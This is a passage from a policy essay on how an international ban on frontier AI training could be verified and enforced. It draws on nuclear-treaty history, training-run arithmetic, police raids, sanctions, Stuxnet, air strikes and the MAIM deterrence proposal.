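AI negotiators could easily end up with a similar compromise. They might ban training at sites large enough for satellites to find but not at smaller ones, because checking those would require inspectors to enter thousands of ordinary buildings. Such an agreement would still make frontier training slower and more expensive. It would also give developers a strong reason to improve distributed training, just as the 1963 treaty moved testing underground.

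Opponents of a complete test ban also argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. This was true, but nobody knew how practical it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Daley expects the same with AI, where opponents can present every hypothetical way of cheating as proof that an agreement can't be verified.

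Distributed training plays much the same role today as the cavity did then. The opponents' worry may be better founded with AI, because one hidden training run might produce what the agreement was meant to prevent, whereas a muffled test was still only one test.

Shared experiments eventually narrowed the technical dispute over nuclear testing. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing a detection system, which negotiators later built into the 1996 comprehensive test ban treaty. Allison and Herzog note that the system is designed to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90 percent of the time. Daley would like a similar group for AI but thinks it would have to work much faster.

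### Which advantages carry over to AI?

Detection has worked best when a weapon depended on something scarce that only large, unusual plants could make. Inspectors have concentrated on plutonium and enriched uranium for this reason. Assembling the bomb can take place in a small laboratory and, as Allison and Herzog note, is much harder to observe. AI has a similar bottleneck in chips, as long as very few companies can make them, but running a finished model is easy to hide.

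Secret weapons programmes were also easier to detect when they relied on foreign suppliers. Libya bought its centrifuges through a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and intelligence agencies that watched the network could see what Libya was doing. Most countries would also have to get AI chips from abroad, but China makes its own.

Secret AI development leaves fewer lasting physical traces than secret nuclear work. In 2003 Iran renovated a Tehran workshop where it had secretly tested centrifuges, and inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium there. A computer's owner can wipe its records in an afternoon, and someone who has finished a training run can put the same chips to legal use the next day.

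It is also harder to tell forbidden AI work from permitted work. Daley draws on a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and have only one use, so satellites can count them, whereas biotechnology is spread throughout legitimate industry. Daley places frontier computing somewhere between the two. That seems right for sites with 100,000 chips, but a site with 100 chips is much closer to biotechnology.

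*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance with an AI agreement and matches them to existing practice. For example, private researchers have used commercial satellite images to spot new tunnels at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. The paper suggests that an AI agreement could copy the promise each side made in the START nuclear missile treaties not to interfere with the other's satellites. For each method that outsiders can use without permission, it also lists ways to evade detection, such as putting a data centre inside a power station, where its electricity use would be hard to notice.

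Harack and colleagues point out that one state cannot reliably learn from outside, including by satellite, what another's chips are computing. AI inspectors would therefore depend more on the host state's cooperation than nuclear inspectors do, and would lose more if the host withdrew it.

### Could hiding become easier than finding?

Allison and Herzog argue that technology may soon favour countries that hide nuclear weapons programmes. Companies keep improving AI, 3D printers and design software because customers pay for them, and these also help secret weapons programmes. Hardly anyone buys nuclear detectors, so governments tend to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. The Additional Protocol followed the discoveries in Iraq, and better analysis of trade data followed the exposure of Khan's network.

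The model gives detection a starting score of 50 and concealment a starting score of 20. As concealment catches up, the chance of discovering a secret programme falls, but never below 10 percent. In the basic version, countries start secret programmes at a rate of one every 20 years. In another, more countries try once concealment has a clear lead. The table shows how many undetected attempts the model produces in ten years.

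| Growth of technology that helps concealment | Basic version | More countries try | More countries try, but detection improves quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 36 months | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Doubles every 25 months | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The basic version produces an average of half an attempt per decade. About a third of attempts escape detection when concealment improves most slowly, and about four-fifths do when it improves fastest. A large early investment in detectors nearly solves the problem if concealment improves slowly, but in the fastest case of the basic version it only reduces undetected attempts from 0.40 to 0.39 per decade. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would do better in that case to restrict the technology that helps concealment, or to give countries fewer reasons to want a bomb.

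Allison and Herzog present the model as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a forecast, and its numbers shouldn't be relied on much. Nobody has measured the starting scores of 50 and 20. To support their rate of attempts, they point to four secret programmes discovered since 1991, two of which had begun before then. This count has the selection problem, because it leaves out any programme that nobody discovered. It also leaves out Libya, which would raise the rate by half.

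The argument about speed is more convincing than the numbers, and it applies to AI projects at least as well as to bombs. An evader can download a better distributed training method as soon as somebody publishes it, but inspectors who need new meters have to design them, agree on them with a rival government, manufacture them and install them in thousands of buildings.

Better software can help bomb-makers design a weapon, but they still need several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of enriched uranium. For plutonium, the IAEA still uses the 8 kg figure that Miller used in 1990. An AI project, by contrast, needs fewer chips every year as algorithms improve, so the sites that inspectors have to find will keep getting smaller.

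## Stopping a project once it is found

Finding a covert project helps only if somebody can stop it before the training run ends, because after that the operators can copy the weights. Before then, inspectors have to notice the project, confirm that it breaks the rules and get a decision from whoever is in charge, and the police or the armed forces have to act.

### The longest run worth starting

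Parshall's limits of four and a half months at today's pace and about two years under a strict ban come from a formula derived for ordinary developers in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022).

A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start. Starting earlier leaves more time for computing, but with older chips, older methods and a smaller budget. If these improve at a combined rate *g*, a run that starts *L* years before the deadline achieves useful computing in proportion to *L* × e^(−*gL*). That is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*, so the longest run worth starting is

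*T* = 1 / (ln *h* + ln *a* + ln *s*)

where *h*, *a* and *s* are the yearly growth factors for computing per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates the three logarithms add up to 2.67, and 1/2.67 of a year is four and a half months.

| Estimate | Computing per dollar | Algorithms | Spending | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 rates | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 6.5 months |
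| Epoch AI, later rates | 1.35 times | 3 times | not counted | 8.6 months |
| Parshall, today's pace | 1.37 times | 3 times | 3.5 times | 4.5 months |
| Parshall, strict ban | 1.06 times | 1.5 times | 1.03 times | 24 months |

Epoch AI leaves out spending because a developer can buy more chips and add them in the middle of a run, but a hidden project may be unable to buy more. In that case only algorithms improve, and at Parshall's rate for a strict ban the formula gives a *T* of two and a half years. However, *T* is a maximum, and a group with twice as many chips can do the same training in half the time.

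A two-month response takes up a much larger share of a short run than of a long one. In Parshall's easier case, where inspectors know the size of the hidden sites, about 2,650 random visits a year give a 95 percent chance of finding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years. If the authorities need the last two months to respond, inspectors have to make about 2,900 visits a year. An evader finishing the same run in four and a half months would need more than five times as many sites, which would make the project easier to find. But inspectors would have only two and a half months to search before the response had to begin, so they would need to make visits at a rate of about 4,800 a year.

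The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a country five days to answer an accusation, according to MIRI, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the treaty's Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection. Inspectors could be inside a suspicious building in about a week if the council decided quickly, but the treaty sets no deadline for its decision. The council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres.

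Whoever makes the decision may also not know how far the covert project has got. One suggestion is to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as the covert one probably has, to see what can be achieved with them. A post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is ambivalent about this, because the shadow project might itself build something dangerous.

### Raiding a private group

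Police in a cooperating state can stop a group quickly by getting a warrant, seizing the chips and arresting the staff. Parshall notes that US officials may be able to search business premises with administrative warrants, which generally require less evidence than criminal ones. The electricity company can also help. In 2018 a public utility in Chelan County, Washington, looked for unauthorised cryptocurrency miners and cut off or fined customers who exceeded their permitted load.

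Cutting the power is the fastest way to stop a run, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can do this for a whole monitored facility from a single point. But it may destroy evidence, because a computer can lose its decryption keys when it shuts down. In 2013, FBI agents arresting Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, distracted him in a public library and grabbed his laptop while he was still logged in. Police raiding a data centre would likewise want to reach the computers while they were still running, and would need technicians who knew how to copy a running system.

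A distributed project is harder to stop because every site holds a complete copy of the model. Raiding the first site inspectors find would warn the others, so the police would do better to trace the others first and raid all the sites on the same day. This takes up more of the available time.

Suppose the project has 131 sites and the police miss 11 of them. The remaining sites have the unfinished model but only 8 percent of the chips, so the rest of the training run would take about 12 times as long. A botnet can recover from a takedown by renting more servers, but this group would have to replace the other 92 percent of its chips on a market that governments controlled. An incomplete raid could still succeed if it came early in the run. If it came after the run had finished, the group would still have the model if the police missed even one copy.

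The trial can take longer, since it is meant to punish the operators and deter others. In January 2012, New Zealand police arrested Kim Dotcom, the founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, and the US authorities shut the site down around the same time. New Zealand's justice minister signed the order to extradite Dotcom in August 2024, more than 12 years later. Extradition also usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, so if only a few countries passed a ban, offenders could avoid extradition by staying in any of the others.

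Some governments would shelter offenders even after signing the treaty. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 alleged members of the ransomware gang REvil at the United States' request. Six weeks later it invaded Ukraine, and this cooperation largely ended. If a host government won't act, other governments can no longer treat the project as a police matter.

### Sanctions and the supply of chips

A government that finds a secret project in another country would normally begin with a private protest, which gives the other side a chance to explain or to close the project without embarrassment. The next step is sanctions, and the draft treaty lists trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

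MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek forbidden technology, but neither seems very encouraging. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006 and carried out five more tests by 2017, despite some of the harshest sanctions ever imposed. The treaty's drafters concede that the consequences were not enough to stop it. Sanctions on Iran worked better for a while. The Security Council first imposed them in December 2006, and Iran agreed to limit enrichment in July 2015. That took eight and a half years, more than four times as long as Parshall's longest run under a strict ban.

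Sanctions are too slow to interrupt a training run, though the threat of them may discourage a government from starting one. Refusing to sell chips is also too slow. It limits what a country can do next year, but the chips it already owns keep running until they wear out.

The treaty's drafters mention a faster option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. The AI Futures Project includes a similar arrangement in its plan for an agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the plan, objects that a government might use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, China might judge that shutting down everyone's chips would hurt the American economy more than its own. This objection seems strong, since governments are unlikely to give a rival the power to badly damage their economy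 when a reckless leader could later take over that rival.

### Countries that never sign

A treaty on superintelligence would probably have to start without some countries. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Four countries in more than 50 years is a good record for a nuclear treaty, but MIRI thinks that one reckless project in a country outside a superintelligence treaty could cancel out the caution of all its members.

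A ban that only some countries joined could make things worse for a time, because careful countries would slow down while careless ones carried on. Researchers might move to places where their work was still legal, and companies there could sell cheaper AI services. Members would also have to pay for spying on every country that hadn't joined.

MIRI proposes an agreement that gives countries incentives to join. Members would get access to supervised computing for approved uses, and poorer members would get help with the costs. Countries that stayed out would get no chips or chipmaking machines and could not sell their AI services to members. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, equip or provide training for banned research anywhere, and researchers who went abroad to do it would risk arrest.

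Trade restrictions could work on most countries, since they import their chips and trade heavily with the United States, China or both. If either of those two stayed out, the agreement would lose much of this power. To address that problem, eva b proposed on the forum LessWrong that a coalition of middle-sized countries use trade restrictions to put pressure even on superpowers. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have leverage over the chip supply, but they rely on the United States for their defence, so they seem unlikely to use it against Washington.

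### What sabotage and bombing have achieved

If sanctions fail, the remaining options are sabotage and military force. Governments have tried both against nuclear programmes.

Stuxnet was malware that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The United States and Israel are widely reported to have built it. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. An early version was circulating by November 2007, and a security company in Belarus discovered the malware in June 2010, so some form of it went unnoticed for at least two and a half years.

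The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. American officials thought it had delayed the programme by 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted this, because Iran replaced the machines within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Iran. It probably delayed the programme somewhat, but it took years to prepare and its builders needed detailed knowledge of the equipment inside the plant, so saboteurs who started from nothing when they discovered an AI project would be too late.

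Air strikes are quicker once a government has decided on them, but the decision can take months:

- *Osirak, 1981.* Israel bombed a French-built reactor near Baghdad in June, more than seven months after its cabinet had approved the attack.
- *Al-Kibar, 2007.* Israeli spies obtained photographs from inside the Syrian reactor in March. Israel destroyed it in September.

Both delays were longer than Parshall's limit for a training run at today's pace.

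Historians still argue about whether the Osirak raid helped. It destroyed the reactor before it ran, ending one route to a bomb, and supporters say that without the raid Iraq might have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to take plutonium from the reactor secretly. After the raid, and apparently in response, Saddam Hussein put far more effort into a hidden enrichment programme, which inspectors missed for a decade. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000. Hamza is a disputed witness, but other evidence also shows a large expansion.

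Al-Kibar is the clearest success. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the site and is not known to have tried again. It did not retaliate, perhaps because Israel said nothing in public, which let the Syrian government avoid humiliation. But Syria had depended on North Korean help and had little nuclear industry of its own. A country with many experts and factories would find it easier to start again.

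Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, so the first campaign evidently had not resolved the conflict. Inspectors still cannot account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. The strikes probably delayed the programme, but they also made it much harder to tell how long the delay was.

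Bombing an AI project might do more lasting damage than bombing Iran's centrifuges, because Iran builds its own centrifuges, whereas most countries couldn't replace thousands of destroyed AI chips. But developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model. If they kept one in another city, they could resume training once they found more chips.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that sabotage could keep the peace without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

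Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would want to stop a rival that was close to superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it and would put everyone in danger if it didn't. They think the government could stop the project, because spies could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone, and data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building it normally, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. They conclude that no state that knew all this would try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

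They set out a ladder of increasingly forceful actions, so that neither side mistakes a small attack for the start of a war:

1. Spying on the developer's staff and offices.
2. Secretly damaging the training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attacking the data centre's cooling or power supply with malware.
4. Bombing the data centre or its power station.
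5. Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to stop well short of bombing in most cases. To make the standoff safer, they propose that states build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and let rivals inspect them so that nobody attacks one that only serves customers. They see the standoff as temporary, and they dismiss voluntary pauses because they expect states to cheat unless there is verification and a threat of force.

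The weakest premise is that states can detect each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly have in mind an enormous American or Chinese data centre. A government planning to cheat could instead spread the work over dozens of ordinary buildings with about 1,000 chips each, which satellites may not be able to identify. Spies might still find them, but the Soviet germ weapons programme shows that a state can keep a large project secret for a long time.

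Secret sabotage also does little to deter developers, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. Stuxnet worked because Iranian engineers didn't know they were under attack. A state that reveals its ability to damage a training run helps the developer find and fix the flaw.

Another difficulty is knowing when to act. The essay on *AI 2040* raises this problem with the AI Futures Project's plan, and it applies equally to MAIM. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but AI has no equivalent warning signal, so a government would have to rely on a panel of experts, who are notorious for disagreeing. It might wait too long, or attack a project that was never going to produce superintelligence.

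MAIM may well describe how the United States and China would behave if one of them came close to building superintelligence. It is less convincing as a way of enforcing a ban, because it works best against the large, visible projects that inspectors could check anyway.

### Enforcing a ban with the threat of war

The treaty's supporters think governments would enforce a ban much more harshly than their past behaviour suggests. A post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would do almost anything to stop it. It says they would spend billions on better inspections, insist on more intrusive ones if those failed, and threaten to destroy the data centres of any country that refused. The post calls this "verification at gunpoint". *If Anyone Builds It* adds that a leader who didn't share the fear would still hesitate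 to defy the United States, China, Russia and several other powers at once.

This is plausible if most of the great powers are convinced. Governments accepted enormous sacrifices in the Second World War, and a country with few allies would have strong reasons to give in. But the argument depends on a level of fear that no major government has shown so far. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*).

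Nuclear weapons make the threat of attack much less credible against the countries most able to build superintelligence. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries attacked their nuclear sites. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China had not yet tested a weapon. An attack on Chinese data centres today could start a nuclear war. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that enforcing the ban might mean war and argues that saving humanity would justify it. A president who thought the chance of extinction was 5 percent, rather than near certain, could reasonably disagree.

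The accusation could also be wrong. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a medicine factory in Sudan, partly because a soil sample seemed to show that it was making a nerve gas ingredient. The evidence later looked weak. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. A data centre would be at least as easy to misjudge as a medicine factory, because forbidden and permitted work run on the same chips.

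Even good intelligence would produce many mistakes if real violations were rare. Suppose governments investigate 100 suspected state projects, of which five are real. If investigators correctly confirm 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the others, about half of the roughly nine projects they confirm will be innocent. Inspections could correct many of these errors, but a state with military secrets may refuse inspectors even when it has no AI project to hide.

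It is also unclear who would decide to use force. The draft treaty lets a member use force on its own if it has "credible evidence" and has tried other methods first, unless the matter is urgent. The Executive Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the rules. But if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, China would sit on the council that reviewed the attack, and the United States could block any finding against itself.

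The AI Futures Project's plan has a similar gap. In one of its scenarios, the American and Chinese presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining and threatening each other by phone. The essay on *AI 2040* asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the plan's authors replied that countries would have to handle such disputes case by case, that this would still be better than the current situation, and that critics were welcome to propose something better.

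Two governments that negotiate each case from scratch could easily spend several months on it. They could save much of that time by agreeing beforehand what evidence would justify shutting down a data centre and who would shut it down.
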